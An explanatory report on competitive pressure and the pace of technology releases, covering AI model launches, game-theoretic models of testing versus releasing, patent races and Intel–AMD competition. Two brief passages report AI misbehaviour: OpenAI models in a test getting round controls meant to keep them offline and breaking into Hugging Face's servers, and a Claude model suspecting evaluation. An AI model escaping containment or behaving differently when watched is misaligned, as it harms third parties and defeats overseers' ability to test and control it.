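# Competitive pressure and the pace of technology releases

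## What is a market race?

On 28 October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) model yet, and gave access only to a selected group of cybersecurity defenders. It promised a broad release "as soon as possible", once it had gathered feedback and worked on the model's guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Carbon ranked first on the general intelligence index of the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, one point ahead of a model from Google's rival Anthropic. On 9 November Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2, which took first place. The next day Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses and subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan, at a quarter of Fable's standard price until the end of the month (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*).

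It is unclear whether Anthropic's launch brought Google's forward. *Google tuvo el mejor modelo de IA durante trece días*, an article from the Spanish technology site Xataka, says Google seems to have had little choice but to respond, though this is the site's own interpretation of the dates. Before Fable 5.2 appeared, Google had already promised a broad release, and a launch across an app, a search engine and a paid programming interface is hard to prepare overnight. But Google had not named a date, as Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* noted in October, so it could have brought the launch forward. An earlier case is similarly uncertain. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, shortly after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" in response to a strong Google model. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reported that a senior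 OpenAI executive denied that the launch was a direct result. She may have been right, but she would probably have denied it either way.

Whatever moved Google's date, both companies sell into a market where the date itself seems to matter. A market race is competition in which the reward depends on finishing before rivals, so speed has value apart from the quality of the product. In ordinary competition the reward depends on the product, so a baker with better bread than the shop across the road will win customers whether that shop opened last month or ten years ago. A patent, by contrast, gives the exclusive right to the inventor who files first and nothing to one who files the same invention a week later. States racing to develop a weapon compete for power rather than profit, but finishing first matters to them for much the same reason.

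In a market race, the first firm to release a product earns a bonus for being first. If a product of a given quality earns *v* and the bonus is *b*, the first firm gets *v* + *b* and a later firm gets *v*. When *b* is zero there is no race, and the larger *b* is relative to *v*, the more quality a firm will give up to be early. Most real markets combine racing with ordinary competition. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other. In *What AI slowdown?*, Nolan (2026) quoted Ara Kharazian, an economist at the company Ramp, who described a price war that was reducing what both could earn. He thought technology markets had traditionally worked this way. Cutting prices is ordinary competition, because a lower price attracts buyers about as well in October as in September, so any racing in those launches was in their timing.

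A market race rewards being early, which distinguishes it from a winner-take-all market, where a slightly better product collects most of the revenue. An architecture competition with a fixed deadline has one winner but is not a race, because entrants gain nothing extra by submitting their drawings early.

### What speed is worth, and to whom

Economists call the bonus *b* a first-mover advantage, the extra profit or power a firm gains from arriving first, regardless of the quality of its product. For instance, a hospital that has trained its staff on one supplier's records system will often keep it when an equally good one comes out a year later. In addition to benefiting from these switching costs, an early firm may get a head start in know-how or control of scarce inputs. It also builds an installed base, meaning the copies of its earlier products that customers still own or use.

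Being first does not guarantee an advantage. A follower can learn from the pioneer's mistakes and spend less on explaining a new kind of product to the public. Book Stacks Unlimited, for example, was selling books online in 1992, three years before Amazon opened its site. So *b* may be small or even negative, and firms may still race because they believe it is large.

Preemption means acting early to take a prize before a rival can. If a small town will never support two discount stores, a chain can preempt its rivals by building there slightly before the town can support one. How early a firm should move depends on how soon a rival might, which economists measure with a hazard rate. This is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a rival that has not yet launched has a 10 per cent chance of launching in any given month, the hazard rate is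 0.1 a month. A firm that waits three months then faces about a 27 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³) that the rival launches first.

Speed can also harm people who had no part in the decision. Such harm is an externality, an effect of an action, good or bad, on people who did not choose it. In July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. Hugging Face bore part of the harm from a test that OpenAI chose to run.

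A race to the bottom happens when competitors lower their standards because the others do, until all are worse off. For example, if haulage firms lengthen their drivers' shifts to match one another, they end up with tired drivers and the same shares of the freight. People also use the phrase for price wars, but this report uses it only for falling standards, since buyers gain from lower prices.

### How an AI model reaches the market

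Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable models. They start building a model with pre-training, in which they run a huge quantity of text and other data through a neural network and adjust it until it predicts the data well. This typically takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Further training makes the model useful by rewarding good answers, finished tasks and refusals of dangerous requests. Staff and outside testers then check the model for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, while engineers build safeguards around it. The company then releases the model and later updates it to correct faults or add abilities. A company can save time at each of these stages, but some are easier to shorten than others. The supply of chips limits how fast pre-training can go, although a company may buy more chips or settle for a shorter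 run. Evaluation is easier to shorten because no physical process determines when testers have looked hard enough. A manager short of time can run the tests alongside the training, cut some of them, or leave some until after the launch.

Releases also often come in steps. From early April 2026, Anthropic gave only a few users access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it at first considered too dangerous to release (DeepLearning.AI, *Behold Mythos!*). On 9 June, it put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards that limit what users can do with it (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Three days later, it announced that it was suspending access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (notice on Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). With Carbon, Google took part in a voluntary testing process with the US authorities and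 planned to widen access while it adjusted its safeguards (Mediafax).

More testing does not always settle the matter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, one of the September models, often showed signs of suspecting that it was being evaluated. The Straits Times reported that the company acknowledged this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A real company chooses among many degrees of testing and access, each with uncertain benefits. The logic is easier to see with only two choices.

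### One release decision

Two firms, A and B, have finished models of about the same quality. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to release now or test for three more months. The figures below are illustrative and show the total value of each outcome to each firm, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
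| **A releases now** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B tests, A gets 8 by testing too and 10 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 3 by testing and 5 by releasing. Releasing gives A 2 more in either case, so A does not need to predict what B will do. The same is true for B. Both therefore release and get 5 each, when they could have gotten 8 each by testing.

That outcome is the only Nash equilibrium in this table, meaning a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Driving on the left is also a Nash equilibrium where everyone does it, because no driver gains by switching to the right alone. Game theorists call a game with the table's structure a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess.

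The loss comes from an externality between the firms. When A switches from testing to releasing, A gains 2 and B loses 5, whichever choice B has made. The same is true in reverse when B switches. Switching is therefore sensible for each firm, but if both do it, each gains 2 from its own switch and loses 5 from its rival's, so both fall from 8 to 5.

Good faith alone would not sustain an agreement to test here, because each firm would do better by breaking it and would know that the same was true of the other. For the agreement to last, something has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 3 for releasing without the extra test would reduce the 10 to 7 and the 5 to 2, making testing the better choice whatever the rival did. A common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at once, could impose such a penalty. Customers who refuse untested products could have a similar effect, and so could the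 prospect of facing the same rival at the next release, if that rival can retaliate.

An untested product may fail. If a firm that releases alone has a 70 per cent chance of earning 10 and a 30 per cent chance of earning nothing, it earns 7 on average. The payoff for a joint release stays at 5, assuming that this figure already allows for failures and that customers let down by one untested product can only switch to another untested one.

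| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 8, 8 | 3, 7 |
| **A releases now** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B tests, A now does better by testing (8) than by releasing (7). If B releases, A does better by releasing (5) than by testing (3). There are two Nash equilibria, one in which both firms test and one in which both release. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Both firms prefer the outcome in which both test, but whether they reach it depends on what each expects the other to do.

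A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to test. If *p* is this probability, testing is worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 5*p*, and releasing is worth 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 2*p*, so testing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A firm that puts the chance at 60 per cent will release, even though it would prefer that both test, and even if its rival has the same preference and the same doubt. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, releasing is worth 5 + 5*p*, which is 2 more than testing at every value of *p*, so a firm will release however confident it is that its rival will test.

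Firms in a prisoner's dilemma will hold back only if the payoffs change. In an assurance game, trust may be enough, because a firm that is sure its rival will test has no wish to cheat. Pacing, which means deliberately developing a technology more slowly than one could so that safety work can keep up, could then hold without penalties. But a promise alone is a weak basis for trust. Even a firm that plans to release gets 7 rather than 5 if its rival tests, so it has a reason to promise restraint whatever it intends. Evidence that the rival can check, such as an outside evaluator's report, is a much stronger basis.

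Public argument about AI often fails to distinguish the two games. An opinion piece in the Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, gives the usual account: if OpenAI spent another six months on safety tests while Anthropic or Google continued at full speed, it could lose its lead, so every company may prefer a more cautious industry while none wants to be cautious alone. Both tables fit that description, since in each the firms get 8 if both test and 5 if neither does, and a firm that tests alone gets 3, the worst result. The description leaves out whether a company that was certain of its rivals' caution would still jump ahead. The piece recommends the same rules for every developer, which could work in either game, but in an assurance game a weaker measure might be enough.

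The launches of 22 September do not settle the question either. Ten days earlier, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both called for slower development of the most advanced systems. But the new models were cheaper variants of existing ones and, as Nolan pointed out, not a major step up in capability. Releasing them was compatible with wanting to slow development at the frontier, so it is not clear evidence of a prisoner's dilemma.

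Whether the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on who bears the loss when an untested product fails. If the firm bears it, through refunds, lawsuits or departing customers, releasing alone is worth 10(1 − *q*) in this example, where *q* is the probability of failure. This is less than the 8 from joint testing once *q* exceeds 20 per cent. If the harm falls on outsiders and the firm doesn't have to compensate them, its payoff stays close to 10 however likely failure is, and the firms are still in a prisoner's dilemma. An accident bad enough to ruin both firms would also change the other cells, and economists have built separate models for that case.

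## Why does a firm speed up when a rival may get there first?

Both firms in the release tables had a finished model and only had to choose a date. For most of a race, though, no firm has finished, and each must decide how much to spend on finishing sooner without knowing when the work will succeed. Economists built their early models of this choice around patents.

### A race without memory

In the simplest model, a firm working at a given speed has the same chance of succeeding next month however long it has been at work, like someone rolling a die until a six comes up. Economists call such a race memoryless. The firm's speed is its hazard rate, *h*. At *h* = 0.2 a year, the firm takes five years on average to succeed. Its rivals together succeed at rate *a*, which is 0.2 with one rival of the same speed and 1.0 with five. The winner gets a prize worth *V*. For each year the firm has to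 wait, the prize loses value at the discount rate *r*, here 0.05.

To win at a given moment, the firm has to succeed then, and no rival can have succeeded before. Multiplying the chance of this by the discounted value of the prize, and adding up over all dates, gives the value of the race before costs:

*hV* / (*h* + *a* + *r*)

Rivals make the race worth less, but the firm's effort depends on how much a little more speed would add. Per unit of *h*, that gain is

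*V*(*a* + *r*) / (*h* + *a* + *r*)²

| Rivals as fast as the firm | *a* | Value of the race | Gain from extra speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80*V* | 0.80*V* |
| One | 0.2 | 0.44*V* | 1.23*V* |
| Three | 0.6 | 0.24*V* | 0.90*V* |
| Five | 1.0 | 0.16*V* | 0.67*V* |

If the prize is £100 million, raising *h* from 0.20 to 0.21 is worth about £0.8 million to a firm with no rival, £1.2 million to a firm with one and £0.7 million to a firm with five. A firm with no rival loses only interest by being slow. With one rival, it may lose the whole prize, so speed is worth more. With many rivals, somebody else will probably finish soon whatever the firm does, so a little extra speed seldom changes who wins. The gain is largest when *a* + *r* equals *h*, which here means the rivals together are slightly slower than the firm. With four rivals as fast as the firm, the gain is already lower than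 with none.

### How firms pay for speed

The table holds the firm's own speed at 0.2, but in a real race every firm adjusts to the others. Whether more rivals make each firm work harder depends on how firms pay for research. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays its whole research budget at the start, as it might for a laboratory. In that model, once there are two firms, each additional rival leads every firm to spend less. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, reworked the model so that firms also pay a running cost until one of them wins, and in this version each additional rival leads every firm to spend more.

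The distinction between running and up-front costs matters because a firm stops paying running costs as soon as the race ends. More rivals reduce the firm's chance of winning in both cases, but they also end the race sooner, which reduces its total running costs. They don't reduce costs it paid up front.

The size of the difference is easier to see in an example. Suppose that doubling a firm's speed takes four times the money, and set the costs so that a lone firm chooses a rate of 0.2 under either assumption. Solving both models for identical firms gives these figures:

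| Firms | Rate per firm, up-front cost | Average wait for the invention | Rate per firm, running cost | Average wait for the invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 5.0 years | 0.20 | 5.0 years |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.0 years | 0.41 | 1.2 years |
| 3 | 0.23 | 1.4 years | 0.48 | 0.7 years |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.0 years | 0.53 | 0.4 years |

Under either assumption, the invention arrives sooner when more firms compete, even if each firm slows down. An AI company has both kinds of cost, since it must commit money to data centres long before it knows how a race will go but can cut its research staff at any time. It is therefore hard to tell from theory alone whether another competitor would make the existing ones spend more.

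Lee and Wilde did confirm another of Loury's conclusions, that firms in such a race spend too much on speed. With one equally fast rival, a firm gains 1.23*V* per unit of extra speed, but its rival loses 0.99*V*, because the firm now wins some races that the rival would have won. Together they gain only about 0.25*V*, from having the invention earlier. Most of the reward for hurrying is thus a transfer from the other firm. Too many firms also enter the race, because each newcomer considers its own chance of winning but ignores the losses it imposes on the others.

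This calculation counts only the winner's profit as the value of the invention, but customers often gain more than they pay, and later inventors learn from earlier ones. In this example, a firm would have too little reason to hurry if the invention were worth more than five times as much to society as to the winner.

The threat of a rival can be enough to make a firm rush. One case in Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, is a race in which a firm can finish sooner by spending more, and knows exactly when it will finish. Suppose the prize is 100 and the discount rate is 5 per cent. Finishing in six years costs 20 and leaves a profit of about 54 in today's money, while finishing in two years costs 90 and leaves almost nothing. A firm that nobody can challenge takes six years. If anyone may enter, a competitor could profit by finishing in five,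 so the firm is safe only if it finishes so early that beating it would lose money. It therefore finishes in two years, spending 70 more to bring forward a prize whose present value rises by only 16.

### Incumbents and newcomers

So far the firms have been identical, but often one of them already sells a product that the new product would replace. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that this incumbent has less to gain from innovating, because part of its new profit only replaces profit it already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect.

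Suppose an incumbent earns 60 from its old product and would earn 100 if it launched a new one. If a newcomer launched the new product instead, the newcomer would earn 50 and the incumbent's profit would fall to 20. If there is no threat from a newcomer, the incumbent gains 40 by launching the product, which is less than the 50 a newcomer would gain.

Gilbert and Newbery (1982), in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, showed why the incumbent may still try harder. If the newcomer is certain to launch unless the incumbent does so first, the incumbent is choosing between earning 100 and earning 20. It would therefore pay up to 80 to launch first, while the newcomer would pay at most 50. The incumbent has more to gain whenever one firm selling both products would earn more than two competitors combined, which is usually the case because competition pushes prices down. In the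 example, the newcomer's launch need not be certain. The incumbent has more to gain than the newcomer once it puts the chance of that launch above a quarter. A chip maker such as Intel, with a processor that still sells and a rival such as AMD preparing a better one, has to weigh the sales a new processor would take from its existing one against the risk that the rival launches first.

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the incumbent can be sure of winning if it spends enough. When success is a matter of luck, the incumbent keeps earning its old profit until someone wins, so it loses less from delay than the newcomer does. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1983) shows that the newcomer may then invest more, at least when the invention would make the old product worthless. The paper models a memoryless race, in which past research doesn't affect the current chance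 of success.

Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to measure these forces in the hard disk drive industry from 1981 to 1998. Desktop computers were moving from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, and established makers were slower than newcomers to introduce the smaller drive. Igami estimated how readily buyers substituted one size for the other, how firms' earnings varied with the number of competitors, and what launch costs would explain their decisions. He then simulated the industry with firms that ignored cannibalization, the loss of old-product sales to the new product. The comparison implied that cannibalization could explain at least 51 per cent of the incumbents' delay. Incumbents were slow even though they had strong reasons to preempt rivals and could launch at lower cost than newcomers.

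This result is useful partly because people often blame such delays on bureaucracy. However, the 51 per cent comes from a simulated industry whose firms correctly anticipate how the market will develop, and real managers may not have done so. Igami also simulated broad patents and found that they sometimes left society better off, by avoiding the cost of excess entry rather than by encouraging innovation. That fits Loury's argument that races attract too many firms.

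### Leaders and laggards

In a memoryless race, past work does not bring success any closer, so nobody is ever ahead. Real projects usually have stages, and rivals can often see roughly how far along each other is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, distinguish the early models, in which a firm chooses its investment once, from those of the 1980s, in which firms watch and respond to one another's progress.

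In a hypothetical race between two firms for a prize of 100, the leader has one stage left. In each round both firms spend 10, and each has an equal chance of being the one that completes a stage. If the firms are level, each has a half chance of winning 100, so its position is worth 40 after the cost of the round. A firm one stage behind has a half chance of drawing level. That chance is worth 20, or 10 after the cost of the round, so the firm carries on. A firm two stages behind has a half chance of being only one behind. That chance is worth 5, but the round costs 10, so the firm gives up, even though it would have one chance in eight of winning the prize if it kept going, and the leader can then finish at its own pace.

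Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that even a tiny lead can decide the race when progress is predictable and immediately visible, because the leader can answer any spurt by the follower. The race stays open if the follower can jump ahead, for example through a lucky discovery or a burst of work that the leader notices too late. Harris and Vickers reached a similar result in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985). In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they added chance to the race and found that firms generally try hardest when they are close together, with the leader trying harder than the follower.

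If this is right, a gap as small as the one point between Google's and Anthropic's best models in October 2026 should make both companies push hardest, although much depends on how long an AI lead lasts. A race with a clear leader should be calmer. But a laggard may be able to take bigger risks, as well as spend more or give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports that falling behind in a laboratory race was associated with more unsafe choices, though this finding was exploratory and the data did not support the preregistered hypotheses.

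A rival's progress is also harder to see when results come long after the work. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) model races in which research yields results only after a delay, as with a space probe that takes years to arrive, and argue that economists have largely overlooked such delays.

### Drug laboratories and disk drives

These models are hard to test, because small changes in their assumptions can reverse their predictions. A firm that spends more when its rival does may be racing, or both may be responding to the same scientific breakthrough. Company accounts help little, because a large firm runs many projects and may be racing in only a few.

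Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, avoided the second problem by using internal records from ten large pharmaceutical companies, covering individual research programmes over more than 17 years. They studied only drug discovery, the search for promising compounds, not the clinical development that follows. People often cited the industry as a prime example of racing. If each discovery were a winner-take-all prize, a company should respond to its rivals' spending, and a rival's success should leave it with less to find.

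Cockburn and Henderson found that spending on research programmes was only weakly correlated across companies, and the correlation disappeared once they allowed for differences in technological opportunity. Changes in one company's spending were not correlated with changes in another's. A company's research was more productive when its rivals' research was going well, which they took as a sign that companies learn from each other's results. Spending on each programme also tended to stay level from year to year, probably in part because research teams are costly to build up or disband.

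The researchers acknowledged that this doesn't rule out strategic behaviour, since some model can be found to fit almost any pattern of spending. But it counts against the idea that companies spend so much racing to make a discovery that they use up its value. One possible reason is that coming second in drug discovery is often worthwhile. Several statins, for instance, sold well alongside one another. Four pharmaceutical companies with an interest in the answer provided some of the study's funding, although its measure of spending was much more detailed than those in most earlier work.

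Rivals' resources may still affect who wins. *Cash breeds Success* models patent races in which outside investors cannot check how hard a firm is working. As a result, a firm in the model is more likely to win the more cash it holds and the less its rivals hold. The study tests this prediction on American drug patents awarded between 1975 and 1999. Such an effect is compatible with Cockburn and Henderson's results, since a poorer firm can lose a race without either side reacting to the other's budget.

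Disk drives offer better evidence of racing. *Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the maker of the drive with the highest storage density could take many customers from its competitors. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that firms trailing the leader innovated more than the leader did, after accounting for technological opportunity, shortage of finance and firm turnover. The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own computers or where there were many entrants. A firm has less reason to watch any particular rival in those cases, so the weaker pattern makes it more plausible that the main result reflects racing.

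Lerner's finding agrees with Reinganum's model but seems to conflict with the idea that laggards give up. Both could be true if the laggards were not far behind. Each new generation of disk drives also gave followers another chance to overtake, whereas a firm two stages behind in a patent race has only one prize to compete for.

### Does more competition mean more innovation?

Researchers who study whole industries usually ask whether stronger competition leads to more innovation. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues examined 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by profit margins, with lower margins indicating more competition. Across 354 observations, each covering one industry in one year, innovation rose with competition up to a point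 and then fell as competition increased further, an inverted U.

Citation-weighted patents peaked at a margin of about 5 per cent of sales, close to the median in the data. On the fitted curve, an industry with a 10 per cent margin would produce about 36 per cent fewer such patents than it would at the peak.

One explanation is that competition affects close rivals and laggards differently. When firms are level, competition cuts the profit they can make without innovating, so they innovate to escape it. A laggard already earns little, and competition mainly reduces what it could earn by catching up, so it has less reason to try. More industries have level firms when competition is weak, and the incentive to escape dominates, whereas strong competition leaves more industries with a leader and a discouraged follower.

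Innovation can change how competitive an industry is, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Aghion and colleagues therefore used policy changes that altered competition for other reasons, including the Thatcher government's privatizations and the European single market, and still found an inverted-U relationship between competition and patents. They also found an inverted U when they used research spending instead of patents, but the coefficients were not statistically significant. That sample was much smaller because many firms did not report research spending before 1990.

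Later work has made the inverted U look less general. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and Competition: An Unstable Relationship*, re-examined the same data and found a positive relationship between competition and innovation before the early 1980s but none afterwards. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. He suggested that British firms may have been closer to one another technologically. That would preserve the explanation for the inverted U but limit where it should appear. The curve is therefore a poor basis for estimating an optimal number of AI companies. It also relies on patents, which measure how much firms invent, and a company can hurry a product to market without inventing anything.

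### Do pioneers keep their markets?

Pioneers in ordinary product markets have a poor record, whereas the patent models assume that the first to finish gets the prize. *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories through historical records and found that 47 per cent of pioneers had failed and that the average pioneer had a market share of 10 per cent. The firms that led these markets during their early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

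Earlier research had found large and lasting advantages for pioneers, but it relied heavily on surveys of surviving firms. These surveys missed pioneers that had gone bankrupt, and a successful firm might call itself the pioneer because nobody remembered the real one. Golder and Tellis avoided both errors. Their comparison with early leaders is less informative, though, since a firm counts as an early leader only if it has already succeeded. Many followers failed too, and a firm deciding when to enter can't ensure that it will succeed. A pioneer years ahead of everyone else also has to create a market on its own, unlike a firm that launches a few weeks before its rival.

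*Disruptive Timing* studies when entrants with new technology should enter a market. In its model, an entrant can sometimes delay or prevent an incumbent's response by choosing when to enter, and the best choice may be to wait.

How much a rival should hurry a firm depends on how much the second firm to finish still earns. Suppose that when one firm finishes, the other gets a share *s* of what the winner gets. The gain from extra speed becomes *V*(*a*(1 − *s*) + *r*) / (*h* + *a* + *r*)². With one equally fast rival and the earlier figures, this gain is 1.23*V* if the loser gets nothing and 0.74*V* if the loser gets half as much as the winner. A firm with no rival gains 0.80*V*, so in the second case the rival no longer makes the firm hurry. If the loser earned a quarter more than the winner, by learning from the winner's mistakes, a firm would gain nothing from extra speed.

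## Why do firms replace products that still sell?

Competition among makers of phones, cameras and computer chips has no end point, unlike a patent race, which ends when somebody wins. These firms finish one product and start on the next, often while the old one is still selling well. Pressure from rivals explains some of this pace, but a firm's own past sales also give it a reason to release something new.

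### Competing with last year's model

A camera is what economists call a durable good. It lasts for years, so each sale takes a customer out of the market for a while. Once most people who want a camera have one, the maker's toughest competition may be the cameras it has already sold, because owners will pay again only for something noticeably better.

Firms could also bring customers back by selling products that wear out sooner. In 1924 the leading light bulb makers formed the Phoebus cartel, which limited bulbs to about 1,000 hours and fined members whose bulbs lasted longer. They needed an agreement because any of them could have won customers with a longer-lasting bulb. *When do firms sell high durability products?* (2025) models how competing bulb makers choose durability, a decision that earlier empirical studies had seldom examined directly. A firm that releases a better model needs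 no such agreement, because it gives owners a reason to replace the old product even though it works as well as ever.

A new model takes sales from the old one, and this cannibalization slowed the disk drive makers in Igami's study. Suppose a company earns £6 million a year selling a camera to first-time buyers and has a better model ready. It can launch the new model this year or spend another year improving it. First-time buyers bring in the same profit whichever model is on sale, so the extra profit comes only from owners who upgrade. More of them will upgrade next year, when the new camera will be better. Launching this year also means writing off some unsold old cameras.

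| £ million over two years | No rival, launch now | No rival, wait | Rival launches, launch now | Rival launches, wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time buyers | 12 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Owners who upgrade | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Unsold old cameras | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 15 | 18 | 7 | 4 |

With no rival, the company waits. If a rival brings out a similar camera this year, the company does better by launching too, because people who buy the rival's camera will not need another for years. If *p* is the chance that the rival launches, then in millions of pounds, launching now is worth 15 − 8*p* and waiting is worth 18 − 14*p*, so the company launches if *p* is above one half. If the rival then doesn't launch, the company has given up £3 million and a year of improvements.

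### Intel with and without AMD

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) estimates how these forces work in the market for PC processors. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of such research, describes the effect of weaker competition on innovation as the most important antitrust issue in this industry, because chips improve so quickly.

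The data cover 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD sold about 95 per cent of PC processors. Speed tests measure a chip's quality directly, so Goettler and Gordon did not have to rely on patents. New chips came out nearly every quarter and performance doubled about every seven quarters, but in more than a fifth of quarters the best chips did not improve. Processors hardly wear out, and 82 per cent of the PCs bought in 2004 replaced an older one.

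Every quarter, each firm in the model sets a price and a research budget. A firm that spends *x* has a chance of *ax* / (1 + *ax*) of improving its chip by 20 per cent, where *a* measures how productive its research is. Otherwise its chip stays the same. Each extra dollar adds less to the chance of success. A firm that has fallen behind has a higher *a*, because catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. Buyers compare the new chips with the one they own and decide whether to upgrade or wait for something better or cheaper. The firms know that anyone who buys today is unlikely to buy again soon, so they charge more than they would if they ignored future sales.

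Goettler and Gordon chose values for seven parameters to make the simulated industry match 15 features of the real one as closely as possible, including average prices, rates of improvement and research spending as a share of revenue. The estimates imply that buyers would pay $194 more for an Intel chip than for an equally good one from AMD, and that AMD's research was nearly twice as productive as Intel's. This difference in productivity helps explain how AMD sometimes had the faster chip with about a quarter of Intel's research budget. Goettler and Gordon then simulated the industry without AMD and, separately, with Intel facing an exact copy of itself. They compared these cases with the choices of an imaginary planner who maximizes the combined gains of buyers and firms.

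| | Intel and AMD | Two equal Intels | Intel alone | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per quarter that the best chip improves by 20 per cent | 59.9% | 50.1% | 62.4% | 86.9% |
| Average price | $194 | $147 | $297 | $44 |
| Industry research spending per quarter | $830m | $652m | $1,672m | $6,672m |
| Total gain to buyers, in present value | $2,978bn | $3,012bn | $2,857bn | $4,032bn |

Without AMD, Intel would have improved its chips 4.2 per cent faster than the two firms did together. Over ten years, that comes to about 25 improvements instead of 24. Buyers would still have been about $12 billion a year worse off, because prices would have been about 50 per cent higher.

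In Goettler and Gordon's model, Intel without AMD competes only with the chips it has already sold, but it can charge much more for each upgrade, so research is more profitable. Competing with AMD gives Intel another reason to improve its chips, but price competition reduces what it earns from each improvement. Two firms that each match Intel compete so hard on price that they innovate least of all. Goettler and Gordon also simulated shutting AMD out of part of the market, as AMD had accused Intel of doing before Intel paid it $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle the claims. Innovation was fastest when AMD was shut out of half the market. Buyers did best when it was shut out of 40 per cent, though they gained little.

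More competition therefore does not always lead to faster innovation. Which effect is larger depends on the industry and on the model's assumptions. When the simulated firms set prices without considering future upgrades, Intel and AMD together innovated slightly faster than Intel alone. The same could happen if buyers cared more about quality and less about price, or if first-time buyers arrived faster, because a sole supplier could then sell to them without having to persuade existing owners to upgrade.

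How easily a laggard can catch up also matters. When catching up was about 40 per cent as easy as estimated, two equal firms innovated 11.2 per cent faster than a single firm. When catching up was no easier than leading, the firms competed hard until one fell seven steps behind and gave up. The leader then slowed down, much as the theory of patent races predicts.

The planner would innovate faster than any of these markets, whereas firms in Loury's model spend too much on speed. The results differ because buyers in these markets receive most of the benefit, about 88 per cent of the combined gains when Intel competes with AMD, so the firms have too little reason to invest. The planner considers only buyers and firms, so the best speed could be lower for a product that might harm other people.

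Nobody has observed this industry without AMD, so the main result depends on how well the model predicts what Intel would have done. The model allows each firm only one product, and it fails a standard statistical test, as models simple enough to solve often do. Such simplifications could cause errors much larger than the 4.2 per cent difference. The safest reading is that AMD had a large effect on prices but little effect on the pace of innovation.

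Intel's later record fits less well with the idea that it would have moved faster without a competitor. For about ten years from 2007, AMD offered little competition in fast desktop chips, and Intel's mainstream desktop range stayed at four cores. AMD launched its much faster Ryzen chips, with up to eight cores, in March 2017, and Intel added six-core chips to its mainstream range that October. But chips take years to design, so Intel must have started work on the six-core chips well before Ryzen went on sale, and manufacturing problems were also slowing Intel down.

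### Releasing by the calendar

The camera company chose its launch date by considering its rival's likely plans. Many firms instead fix the interval between products in advance, a practice known as time pacing. *The Art of Continuous Change* (Brown and Eisenhardt, 1997) compared product development at six computer businesses, given invented names, between 1993 and 1995. Titan worked to an 18-month cycle, and Midas replaced its core product every 24 months. Cruising released a new product in each line every 12 months and a new platform every 24 months. These three delivered most of their projects on time. The other three had no fixed interval, and their projects often ran late or stopped and started.

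A regular schedule makes it easier to move staff from one project to the next. At Midas, senior engineers began designing the next core product while the previous one was going into manufacturing. The rest worked on small projects for six months and then joined them. At the businesses without a schedule, projects ended unexpectedly, so managers sometimes had too few people for an important project and at other times had to invent work for idle staff.

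Rushing to answer a competitor can hurt even the firm that does it. Midas once broke its schedule to release an extra product in response to a competitor. The extra product took resources from the core product, which came out late, and salespeople struggled to explain how the two differed. Sales of the core product suffered, and managers vowed never to do it again.

The comparison makes time pacing look better than the evidence warrants. Brown and Eisenhardt counted a business as successful partly because its projects were on schedule, so a business that kept to a timetable was more likely to qualify. They also left out three businesses with middling results. A timetable doesn't free a firm from pressure from its rivals, either. Cruising's managers were considering cutting their interval to nine months to keep up with competitors.

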